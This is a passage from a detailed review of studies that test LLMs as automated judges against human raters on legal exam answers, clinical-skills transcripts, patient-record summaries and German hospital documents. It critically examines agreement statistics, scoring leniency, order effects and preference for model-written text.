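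Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that 22 of the 26 judges sided with B and C, because they averaged at least 5 on these answers. This slightly overstates the agreement. Only 16 of the 22 averaged between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's scores, while four averaged slightly less and two averaged more. On the first answer, the three judges in the table also called the reasoning acceptable, a category none of the examiners had chosen. But no judge consistently shared A's view. Of the other four judges, three averaged between 4.5 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A, with an average of 2.3, although it gave one of the three answers 5.5.

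Akarajaradwong and colleagues also overstate agreement on the other 12 answers when they call it universal. The judges' average scores for these answers ranged from about 4.7 to 7.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Examiner A gave one of the 12 answers a 0, while B gave it a 4 and C gave it a 3. The three contested answers still caused most of the disagreement between the examiners, whose Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 on all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three. For the three judges in the table, alpha was 0.77 on all 15 answers and 0.79 without the contested ones.

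This result suggests that using any single human as the reference is risky. Across all 15 answers, Claude Opus 4.7's scores correlated at 0.70 with B's and 0.68 with C's, but at only 0.32 with A's. Qwen 3.5 Plus's scores correlated at 0.67 with A's, but at only 0.32 with B's and 0.44 with C's. A researcher would therefore choose Qwen if they had only A's scores, but Claude if they had only B's or C's. Fifteen answers are too few for the exact values to be reliable, but this problem can't be detected in most studies with one human marker, including the ventilation study.

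Averaging the examiners' marks does not solve the problem either. The average for the first contested answer is 5.3, and all three judges in the table came within 0.7 of it, although every examiner's own mark was at least 1.7 points away. Compared with the average, those judges would look accurate for giving marks that no examiner thought right. Averages work well when raters make independent errors around a shared standard, as in Uto's model of essay scoring, but here the examiners held different standards.

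The judges' closer agreement with each other also does not show that B and C were right. Akarajaradwong and colleagues call A's view the minority reading, but two examiners against one is weak evidence of what most Thai examiners think. The disagreement could have large consequences for candidates, since A scored the three contested answers an average of 5.3 points lower than B did, in an examination with 30 points and a pass mark of 15. Adding a sentence about missing citations to the regulation would probably do more to settle such cases than using a better judge.

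### Clinical-skills examinations

Medical schools test practical skills with objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs). Students move between stations, and at many of them they interview or examine an actor playing a patient. Examiners score each performance with a checklist, rating scales or both. An LLM judge normally works from a transcript.

The review by Li and colleagues cites a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-4's scores and experts' scores on gathering information from patients. But the original paper, *MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports 0.90 for that task and 0.92 for choosing and justifying physical examinations. The "students" were LLMs, which worked through written cases based on an American licensing examination. The table compares correlations with the experts' average score to correlations between pairs of experts.

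| Part of the examination | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Between pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the patient | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.77 to 0.89 |
| Physical examination | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Closing the consultation | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.89 |
| Diagnosis | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 to 0.95 |

For questions to the patient, the judge only had to decide whether each one matched a prepared list and was not a repeat. Closing the consultation involved explaining the findings, answering difficult questions and showing compassion. Yao and colleagues attribute GPT-4's low correlation on the closing to its more subjective criteria, but the experts agreed well with each other on this part, and GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4. The low correlation therefore looks more like a weakness of GPT-4 than a result of the criteria.

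The correlation of 0.92 is also less reliable than it looks, because it seems to rest on only ten cases. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, was just 0.53, so a few very high or very low scores probably produced much of the correlation.

Studies with human students also find the highest agreement on checklists. In *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, ChatGPT and Gemini each reached a kappa of 0.89 with a human reviewer on whether students had covered 55 elements of a medical history. This matches the agreement between many pairs of human raters, although the 660 verdicts come from only 12 sets of ratings.

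In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring in a Voice-Based Virtual Standardized Patient*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 92 medical students at a teaching hospital in Beijing. Each student interviewed a simulated patient by voice, and DeepSeek-V3 and one of ten teachers each scored the interview. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the model's and the teachers' scores was 0.54 for information gathering, scored on a checklist of about 40 items, and 0.29 for communication, scored on ten broader criteria.

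Part of that difference comes from the teachers, who had not practised marking together. Differences in their severity accounted for 52% of the unexplained variation in their communication scores, but only 23% in their information-gathering scores. Nearly all the students also did well, with half of the teachers' total marks falling between 91 and 95 out of 100. The ICC for the total was 0.51, and Gao and colleagues estimate that it would have been about 0.72 with a wider range of students.

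Agreement also depends on the station's format. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.41 between GPT-4o-mini and human evaluators over 67 dialogues from 14 stations. The ICC rose to 0.85 when only stations where the student talked to a patient and had no documents to interpret were counted.

Models agree less closely with experts on rating scales. *Benchmarking Generative AI for Scoring Medical Student Interviews* (2025) tested four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on a 28-item scale for interviewing skills. The models matched the experts' scores exactly on 27% to 44% of items, depending on the model and prompt, and came within one point on 67% to 87%.

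Two studies from the same Japanese department show how much models can differ in severity. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* (2025), Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues had GPT-4 score 11 students on six skills, each from 1 to 6. Its median total was 30, compared with 24 from physicians, and the intraclass correlation for the total was zero. The physicians had watched videos, while GPT-4 had only transcripts and the students' notes.

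In *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators*, Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues (2026) gave the models and the educators the same 40 transcripts of junior doctors. The models scored more harshly than the educators, whose average was 5.2, compared with 4.1 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) were 0.22 and 0.04 respectively. For several skills on this rubric, a 5 means that the doctor can work without direct supervision, and a 4 means that supervision is still needed. Teachers who know what their hospital expects of junior doctors may draw that line differently from a model that has seen no scored examples.

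Telling a judge how strictly to mark can change its severity, but only imprecisely. In *AI-simulated clinical consultations*, Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, play the doctor, the patient and the examiner in four paediatric stations. The simulated examiner marked very leniently, so they told it to be strict before comparing it with three clinicians. On individual criteria, its average weighted kappa with the clinicians was 0.39, slightly above the 0.33 between clinicians. But its overall grade was below the clinicians' majority grade at two stations, including a "borderline" for a consultation that all three clinicians had given a clear pass.

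## Summaries of patient records scored with a validated instrument

Hospitals have begun to use LLMs to summarise the records of patients whom a doctor is about to see for the first time. Someone has to check that the summaries are accurate and complete, but this can take physicians more time than the summaries save. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM judge could do the checking. The study is now a standard citation for LLM judges in medicine. Its human scores are more reliable than those in most of the examination studies, because several trained physicians scored the summaries with an instrument that the same research group had already tested.

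### The instrument and its nine attributes

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how nine physicians, software developers and other specialists adapted the instrument, known as the PDSQI-9, from an older scale for notes written by doctors. They added attributes for citations and stigmatizing language, and rewrote others to catch invented or missing facts.

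Eight attributes have a scale from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score. For *Thorough*, a summary gets a 5 if it omits nothing relevant, a 3 if it omits one fact that the doctor needs to act, and a 1 if it omits several. An example is a consultant's advice that the family doctor should order a bone-density scan. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, the fact is useful but the doctor doesn't need to act on it, so omitting it lowers the score less.

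The table shows how closely five physicians agreed on each attribute.

| Attribute | What the physician assesses | Median score | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Source references are present and correct | 4 | 0.77 |
| Succinct | No redundancy | 4 | 0.66 |
| Thorough | No relevant omissions | 4 | 0.42 |
| Organized | Logical order and grouping | 3 | 0.40 |
| Accurate | No false or invented statements | 5 | 0.39 |
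| Useful | Relevant to the intended reader | 3 | 0.35 |
| Synthesized | Facts combined into a clinical picture | 3 | 0.31 |
| Comprehensible | Clear language | 5 | 0.15 |
| Stigmatizing | Presence of stigmatizing language (yes or no) | – | – |

Agreement was highest on citations, probably because a summary with none is easy to spot and scores a 1. Alpha was low for *Comprehensible* partly because the scores varied little, with most at 4 or 5 and none at 1. *Synthesized* was hard to score because physicians first had to decide whether the summary needed any interpretation beyond the facts in the notes, and they were unanimous on that for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

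### Setting the judge against the physicians

The notes came from 200 patients of UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin and Illinois, each with three to five earlier visits. GPT-4o wrote 100 of the summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. The researchers wanted summaries of widely varying quality, so they gave the smaller models only instructions designed to produce errors, such as invented or omitted facts. GPT-4o received a random mixture of good and bad instructions.

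Five of the seven physician raters had one to five years of postgraduate experience, and the other two had at least ten. They trained on three example cases and practised on three more before scoring independently.

Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries to develop the prompts and train some of the judges, and kept 40 for the test. Each judge received the notes, the summary, the specialty of the intended reader and the rubric, typically about 4,700 words. A single judge scored each summary seven times, and the researchers compared the median of those scores with the median of the physicians' scores.

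They describe the reference as the median of seven physicians, but not every physician rated every summary. The instrument study had 779 completed evaluations, or about four per summary if they cover all 200.

### Results for single judges

The best judge was o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, with five scored examples in its prompt. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, a positive difference means that the judge gave a higher score than the physicians, and the range in brackets covers the middle half of the differences.

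| Judge | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, five examples | 0.818 | 0.677 | 0.826 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| o3-mini, no examples | 0.803 | 0.665 | 0.814 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Group of o3-mini agents | 0.768 | 0.623 | 0.785 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0.788 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| Mixtral 8x22B, extra training | 0.746 | 0.459 | 0.767 | 1 (0 to 1) |
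| Mixtral 8x22B, no examples | 0.733 | 0.429 | 0.763 | 1 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.730 | 0.574 | 0.771 | 0 (0 to 1) |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0.809 | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, extra training | 0.560 | 0.350 | 0.624 | 0 (0 to 2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 0.332 | 0.151 | 0.377 | 0 (−2 to 1) |

The order of the judges depends on the statistic. Without examples, Mixtral and GPT-4o have almost the same ICC, but Mixtral's alpha is much lower. Croxford and colleagues used the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores severity and leniency, so typically scoring a point too high did not lower Mixtral's ICC. Adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt lowered its ICC and alpha but raised its Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scores.

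Extra training helped the small Llama model far more than Mixtral. The researchers first trained Llama to reproduce the physicians' scores, which raised its ICC only from 0.332 to 0.356. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The better answer contained the physicians' median scores, and the worse one contained the same scores raised by a point, to discourage leniency. After this step the ICC was 0.560. The two trained versions also differed in other training settings, so DPO may not explain all of the improvement.

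Even the trained Llama stayed well below o3-mini, which had no extra training. A later review, *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), wrongly lists instruction tuning among the methods with the highest reliability in this study. The best trained judge, Mixtral, ranked below both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

A physician took about 10 minutes to score each summary, which costs $50 at the assumed rate of $300 an hour. A single run of o3-mini with five examples took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents. However, the ICC of 0.818 is for the median of seven runs, so a hospital that copied the tested method would pay about 35 cents per summary, which is still less than 1% of the cost of one physician.

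Croxford and colleagues also tested the judges on a second task, in which models had listed a patient's current diagnoses from a daily progress note in MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. The judges used a different rubric and also received a list of correct diagnoses. On 31 of these summaries, o3-mini again did best, with an ICC of 0.710. The preprint doesn't report human–human agreement for this task, so it is unclear whether o3-mini did worse or the physicians were harder to match.

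### Why GPT-4o gave a 5 and o3-mini a 2

Croxford and colleagues attribute o3-mini's lead over GPT-4o to reasoning. The gap was widest on *Cited*, *Organized* and *Synthesized*, which require the judge to compare the summary with the notes as a whole. Their example is a summary written for an emergency physician, which the human raters had given a median score of 2 for *Synthesized*.

GPT-4o gave the summary a 5. Its explanation, that the summary grouped medical themes and integrated them into an overall clinical picture, mostly repeats the rubric's description of a perfect score and could apply to almost any summary. o3-mini gave the summary a 2, with the explanation that the statements were only loosely grouped and that the summary did not single out the acute problem an emergency physician would need to know about.

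o3-mini's explanation is much more specific, but it doesn't fit the rubric perfectly. Under the rubric, a 2 is for unnecessary interpretation or for accurate facts grouped inappropriately, while a 3 is for facts listed separately when the writer could have connected them. The fault that o3-mini described sounds closer to a 3. Its score matched the physicians' median, but that does not show that it applied the scale as they did.

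One chosen example also isn't enough to show that reasoning caused the better results. Without examples in the prompt, o3-mini's ICC was 0.803 and GPT-4o's was 0.730, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two models differ in ways other than reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was only slightly ahead of GPT-4o.

GPT-4o had also written half of the 200 summaries, so it might have favoured its own work. Croxford and colleagues found no sign of this. GPT-4o's agreement with the physicians did not differ significantly from Mixtral's on summaries from any of the three sources, and GPT-4o often scored its own summaries lower than Mixtral did, although Mixtral was lenient in general. But the test used only 40 summaries divided among the three sources, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

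### How a discussion led to too high a score

The researchers also had several LLM agents discuss each summary while another LLM, the orchestrator, led the discussion and set the final scores. They gave the agents in some groups the personalities of different doctors, such as a perfectionist and an efficient multitasker, and told the agents in others to score high, low or in the middle. The best group used o3-mini for the orchestrator, a high-scoring agent and a low-scoring agent, and reached an ICC of 0.768. The eight groups whose agents were all GPT-4o each did worse than GPT-4o alone.

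In one case, the physicians' median for *Organized* was 3. Working alone, o3-mini also gave a 3, because one statement had the wrong timing and disrupted the grouping. In the group of agents, the high-scoring agent gave a 5 for the clear chronological order. The low-scoring agent, which should have looked for faults, also gave a 5. The orchestrator had instructions to analyse the agents' arguments critically, but it cited their agreement and gave a 5.

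The agents all ran on the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that the score was right. A group cost 16 cents and took 69 seconds, about three times as much as a single run of the best judge.

The comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because its result is a median of seven runs, while each group scored the summaries only once. The best group did have one advantage, in that its errors were spread fairly evenly above and below the physicians' scores, while o3-mini alone tended to score too high.

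### How close 0.818 is to human agreement

Croxford and colleagues call the judge's ICC of 0.818 comparable to the physicians' ICC of 0.867 with each other. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the physicians' ICC is for the average of five people's ratings, while the judge's is for the average of only two sets of medians, one from the physicians and one from the judge.

A standard formula converts them to the agreement expected for single ratings, where k is the number of ratings in the average:

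ICC (single) = ICC (average) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC (average))

For the five physicians, this gives 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867), or about 0.57. For the judge and the physicians' median, it gives 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha is similar in both cases, at 0.575 and 0.677, so most of the gap between ICC and alpha in this study comes from averaging.

The physicians' median was easier to match than one physician's scores, so this comparison doesn't show that the judge did better than the physicians. If physicians give a summary 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, a judge that gives it a 3 matches the median exactly, although only one physician chose that score.

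Uto's method for essay scoring allows a fairer comparison. If two physicians' scores correlate at 0.57, the average of four physicians' scores has a reliability of about 0.84. A judge as error-prone as one physician would then correlate with that average at √(0.57 × 0.84), or 0.69, and a perfect judge at √0.84, or 0.92. By this rough estimate, o3-mini's median score over seven runs was about as good as one trained physician's score. The estimate treats medians as averages and assumes the 40 test summaries were typical and the physicians' errors were independent.

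The study also found that replacing one of the physicians with o3-mini, or adding it as an eighth rater, did not significantly change the panel's ICC. But one rater has limited influence on a panel of that size, so a somewhat worse judge might have given the same result.

### What the pooled figure leaves out

The ICC of 0.818 combines attributes that have little in common. The physicians' median score was 5 for *Comprehensible* and 3 for *Organized*, so a judge could agree with them to some extent by giving every summary those two scores. Strong agreement on citations could also hide poor agreement on omissions, which matter more for safety. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, recommends validating a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. It cites a study by Williams and others in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on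 only some of eleven criteria.

Pooling also makes the result look more precise than it is. The 95% confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, is about as narrow as 300 independent observations would give, which is roughly the number of five-point scores in the test. But those scores come from only 40 summaries, and scores for the same summary tend to be correlated. An interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

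The deliberately bad summaries probably also raised agreement, by widening the range of quality. If hospitals' real summaries had half as much true variance in quality, and the judge and physicians made errors of the same size, the ICC would fall from 0.818 to about 0.69.

Human raters can show low agreement on ordinary summaries when nearly all of them are good. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o summarise 31 calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Two of seven junior doctors rated each summary with a version of the older scale from which the PDSQI-9 was adapted. The average score was 4.6 out of 5. The raters gave identical scores 62% of the time, but their average weighted kappa was only 0.19. The narrow range of scores is only part of the explanation,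 because the raters also had less training than the Wisconsin physicians and disagreed about what counts as a hallucination.

### A median difference of zero

The median difference between o3-mini's scores and the physicians' was zero, but a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether differences lean in one direction, gave a p-value below 0.001. Both results can hold at once. Suppose a judge gives 300 scores, of which 165 match the physicians' median, 90 are a point too high and 45 are a point too low. The median difference is zero because more than half of the scores match, but twice as many scores are too high as too low, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

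The actual differences followed a similar pattern, and Croxford and colleagues report that o3-mini usually matched the physicians or scored one point higher. For a hospital, this leniency matters more than equal severity would, because a lenient judge is more likely to pass a summary with a serious omission. On the scale for *Thorough*, one point can separate a summary that omits a fact the doctor must act on from one that omits only background details.

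### The journal version and newer judges

The study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* later in 2025. *LLM Judges Align with Clinicians on Clinical Summaries*, a news report on that version, mentions only small differences in agreement between medical specialties. The test could hardly have detected large differences reliably, because it included only four summaries for emergency or urgent care and three for neurology or neurosurgery.

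Eight of the nine attributes have five-point scales, and the physicians often disagreed about how to apply them. Later reviews sometimes make the task sound simpler. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), for example, groups the study with structured tasks that have yes-or-no rubrics and need little interpretation.

All the judges in the study date from 2024 or early 2025. The best evidence on newer judges comes from studies of other tasks, including the German *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, which uses similar criteria. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) had versions of Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini score answers to five sets of clinical cases. On emergency cases, Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time, while physicians agreed with each other 88% of the time. On landmark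 diagnostic cases, Gemini's agreement with physicians was 68%, but Claude's and GPT-5's was only 28% to 30%. No model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five sets without further adaptation.

*AI Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Liao and Chen, 2026), a set of training slides by two co-authors of the Wisconsin study, recommends that hospitals keep checking their judges against human ratings once the judges are in use.

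## German hospital documents: replacing the expert panel with a judge

The Wisconsin study's ICC of 0.818 covers only English text, and the study does not show which decisions would change if a hospital replaced its physician raters with a judge. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues at the university hospital in Essen examined those decisions in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). They gave six open-weight models four sets of German documents that experts had already rated. The table's last column shows how closely the experts agreed with each other, measured by Gwet's AC1 or, for ordered scores, AC2.

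| Documents | Experts | Judge's task | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | three or four clinicians | score seven criteria from 1 to 5 | 0.96 |
| 97 summaries of nursing notes | at least four raters | score eight criteria from 1 to 5 and answer two yes-or-no questions | 0.80 (scores); 0.96 (yes or no) |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model | four clinicians | choose the better text on five criteria, or declare a tie | 0.78 |
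| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | two oncologists | decide whether the section contains an error | 0.89 |

The criteria for the scored summaries come from the PDSQI-9, the instrument used in Wisconsin. The letters explain the recommendations of a molecular tumour board, a group of specialists who use genetic findings to choose cancer treatments. In Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, oncologists graded each error in these letters as minor, major or critical (a risk of harm to the patient) and found at least one critical error in 15 of the 50 letters. For the audit, a section counted as faulty if either oncologist had marked a major or critical error in it.

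The judges, all from 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral's Magistral Small, Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each judge worked in three set-ups: with the plain rubric, with added rules from the codebook used to train the experts, and with example judgments. In a fourth set-up, three of the models voted.

### Agreement in each format

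Agreement on the scored summaries looks high. The judges' AC2 with the experts was 0.62 to 0.87 for the reports and 0.69 to 0.86 for the nursing notes. On the nursing notes, the best judges agreed with the experts more closely than the experts agreed with each other.

But AC2 can be high even when a judge never gives the right score. With the quadratic weights used here, a score that is one point off on a five-point scale gets 15/16 of full credit. Suppose the experts give every summary a 4 and a judge gives every summary a 5. Weighted agreement is 0.938, chance agreement is 0.469, and AC2 is (0.938 − 0.469) / (1 − 0.469), or 0.88, which is higher than any judge in the audit achieved on these summaries.

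The average error in points is a stricter test. On the report summaries, every judge's error was significantly larger than the human benchmark of 0.53 points. On the nursing summaries, most judges' errors did not differ significantly from the human benchmark of 0.82 points.

Agreement was much lower when the judges had to choose between two discharge summaries, with an AC1 of 0.20 to 0.50. Part of the drop comes from the statistic, because AC1 gives no credit for near misses. Each format also used different documents, so the audit can't show that choosing is harder than scoring. The judges still fell well short of the clinicians, whose AC1 on the same pairs was 0.78.

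On the letters, recall (the share of faulty sections a judge found) ranged from 0.13 for MedGemma to 0.90 for the largest Qwen3 model without reasoning, both with the added rules. AC1 hardly reflects this difference. Its median was about 0.84, and the judge with the best recall had the lowest AC1, at 0.52.

The published miss rate and its confidence interval suggest that about 88 of the 710 sections were faulty. A judge that never reported an error would then have an AC1 of about 0.86, above the median for the real judges. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3's AC1 of 0.52 means it found about 79 of the faulty sections but also flagged about 200 that the oncologists had accepted. Someone checking its warnings would have to reread nearly 40% of the sections.

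### Criteria, rules and examples

The judges' agreement with the experts usually depended more on the criterion than on the choice of model. On the nursing summaries, every judge's average error for *comprehensible* was between 0.26 and 0.40 points, while no judge's AC2 for *accurate* exceeded 0.68. For *succinct*, the error was 0.31 to 0.65 points on the nursing summaries but 1.05 to 1.40 on the reports. A judge that applies a criterion well to one kind of document may therefore apply it badly to another.

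A few criteria were also sensitive to the prompt. For *thorough*, errors on the nursing summaries ranged from 0.59 to 2.19 points, and some of the worst results came from prompts with the added rules. The experts had trained with these rules, but adding them to the prompt increased every model's scoring error, by up to a quarter of a point. Kucia and colleagues also found that a full rubric lowered their best model's agreement with human raters on the ELLIPSE essays.

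Examples were more useful, but not for every task. They improved all six models' choices between discharge summaries, by 14 percentage points for GPT-OSS. In error detection, they raised one Qwen3 model's recall by 17 points and lowered another's by 15. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats. The vote among three models brought no measurable gain.

Reasoning did not consistently help either. With the added rules, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 found 62% of the faulty sections, compared with 90% for the version without reasoning, but a larger share of the reasoning version's warnings were correct.

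### When the experts were unanimous

The Essen researchers also grouped the texts by how strongly the experts agreed, and compared the distributions of the judges' and experts' scores. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the scored summaries, the divergence was largest where the experts were unanimous. The researchers conclude that judges differ most from humans when the humans agree most with each other, and suggest that the judges' scores drift towards the average.

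The measure produces some of this pattern. If four experts give a summary a 4 and the judge gives it a 5, the divergence is 1. If two experts give a 4 and two give a 5, the divergence is 0.31, whether the judge gives a 4 or a 5. The average error in points fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose, so the judges' scores were no further from the experts' on the unanimous items.

The result is still worrying. When experts disagree, a judge's apparent error may only reflect an unreliable reference score, but that explanation is much weaker when three or four clinicians independently gave the same score.

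The evidence that the judge's scores drift towards the average is weaker. A judge that avoids extreme scores would produce this pattern if the experts were unanimous mainly about very good or very bad summaries. However, GPT-OSS with examples, the judge that the researchers examined most closely, scored most criteria too high. A more direct test would compare the spread of the judge's scores with that of the experts', as in the essay studies.

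### Swapping the two texts

Each judge saw every pair of discharge summaries twice, once with the doctor's text first and once with the model's text first. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 17% for the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 34% for MedGemma. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* found that only 3 of 49 medical studies had checked for an effect of order.

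Some flips were probably random, because several judges also changed their verdicts when they were given the same pair again in the same order. But the flips mostly favoured the text in first place, and random flips should go both ways. MedGemma matched the experts' majority 54% of the time when the doctor's text came first and only 30% when it came second. Magistral's figures were 52% and 33%, while GPT-OSS's barely changed, at 50% and 48%.

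The favoured position may depend on how good the texts are. *Fragile preferences* found that LLMs choosing between job applicants or between room colours tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were weak.

Flipped verdicts are also less likely to be right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on a general benchmark with known answers. Verdicts that stayed the same in both orders were correct 60% to 69% of the time. When the verdict flipped, the one from the first order was correct 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. A hospital could therefore run the judge in both orders and send the pairs with flipped verdicts to a physician.

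### Preference for model-written text

When the order of the two summaries was swapped in the Essen audit, all the judges switched towards the model's summary more often than towards the doctor's. The odds ratio was 2.6 for GPT-OSS and 13.8 for MedGemma. The researchers interpret this as a preference for model-written text, but a preference for whichever text comes first would have the same effect. A judge that picks the doctor's summary when it comes first, and the model's summary after the swap, has picked the first text both times.

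Averaging the two orders removes most of this problem. After averaging, every judge in the order test matched the experts' majority less than 54% of the time, although the experts preferred the doctor's text in 85% of their verdicts. The judges did not share that strong preference, and MedGemma seems to have chosen the model's text more often than the doctor's.

Averaging over both orders can also understate a judge's preference. *AI–AI bias* gives the example of a judge that picks the first text 80% of the time and, in the remaining cases, picks the model's text 90% of the time. On average, this judge chooses the model's text in only 58% of cases.

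One of the Qwen3 judges had also written the model summaries. The researchers doubt that self-preference explains much, because other judges switched towards these summaries even more often. But that comparison mixes the effect of authorship with the effect of order.

Studies that score texts one at a time avoid order effects. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared a care team's replies to 157 questions from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic with those of a GPT-4 bot. Clinicians who did not know who or what had written each reply rated the care team's higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and lower only for empathy. By contrast, GPT-4o gave the bot an average of 17.7 out of 20 and the care team 15.8. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 also scored the bot higher, by similar margins.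 The paper gives contradictory results for GPT-4. These are all older models.

Length may explain much of this preference. *The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026) compared 71 human experts with six LLMs. The LLMs favoured AI-written answers, although neither group could reliably tell who had written them. The LLMs also gave longer answers higher scores, which the humans did not, and still scored long answers highly when the researchers paired them with the wrong questions. In Hao and colleagues' study, however, the bot's replies were hardly longer than the care team's (135 words against 132), so length can't be the whole explanation.

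### Which decisions would change

For the decision test, the Essen researchers chose a judge for each format that agreed well with the experts. They used GPT-OSS with examples for scoring and choosing, and the largest Qwen3 with the added rules and without reasoning for finding errors. Other judges did about as well statistically, so these two were not shown to be the best. The researchers then compared each judge's verdicts with the experts' consensus.

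| What the researchers counted as a change | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A score in a different category from the experts' consensus | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| A different winner between two discharge summaries | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| A faulty section of a letter that the judge accepted | 10.2% | 5% to 18% |

The direction of the changes is more informative than the first figure, which doesn't show their size. GPT-OSS scored at least 101 of the 105 report summaries too high for *succinct*, and its scores for all 105 averaged 1.31 points above the experts'. The next table gives the average difference for other criteria. The researchers did not use *cited* or *abstractive* for the reports.

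| Criterion | Report summaries | Nursing summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensible | +0.88 | +0.32 |
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |
| Organized | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| Cited | – | +0.49 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |
| Abstractive | – | −0.99 |

Leniency on *accurate* matters most for patients, because it can let a false statement through. An anchor set could correct consistent differences like this, but a hospital would need one for each kind of document. For example, applying the reports' correction for *useful* to the nursing scores would make them worse.

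The 41.7% for discharge summaries is 73 of 175 verdicts (35 pairs on five criteria). The experts preferred the doctor's text in 148 verdicts and the model's in 13, and were tied in 14. GPT-OSS preferred the doctor's text in 116 and the model's in 59, and never declared a tie. If all 14 ties count as changes, the totals imply that between 46 and 52 verdicts moved from the doctor's text to the model's, and that GPT-OSS reversed at least 7 of the 13 verdicts in which the experts had preferred the model's text. A general preference for model-written text therefore can't explain all of its errors.

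Always choosing the doctor's text would have changed only 27 verdicts, or 15%. A hospital that relied on GPT-OSS would still have concluded that doctors write better discharge summaries, but it would have thought the difference much smaller than the experts did.

### What a second panel might have changed

The audit had no second panel of experts, so we don't know how many of these decisions other clinicians would also have changed. For the letters, we can make a rough estimate from the agreement between the two oncologists. If their AC1 of 0.89 refers to major and critical errors, and 88 sections were faulty, both oncologists flagged only about 21 of them. Each oncologist alone would then have missed an average of 38% of the faulty sections, compared with 10% for Qwen3.

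Qwen3 also raised about 200 apparent false alarms, so it was not necessarily the better checker. The oncologists could have no false alarms by this standard, because anything either of them flagged counted as an error. Some of Qwen3's apparent false alarms may have been real errors that both oncologists missed.

The best comparison for scores comes from South Africa, in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). A second panel of specialists rescored 30 diagnoses that a first panel had scored from 1 to 5, and gave a different score 63% to 70% of the time, depending on the criterion. Three LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) differed from the first panel 68% to 80% of the time on a larger set. By that standard, changing 57.2% of scores is not unusual. However, the second panel's scores were sometimes higher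 and sometimes lower than the first's, while the LLMs scored consistently lower, a bias that averaging over many texts would not remove.

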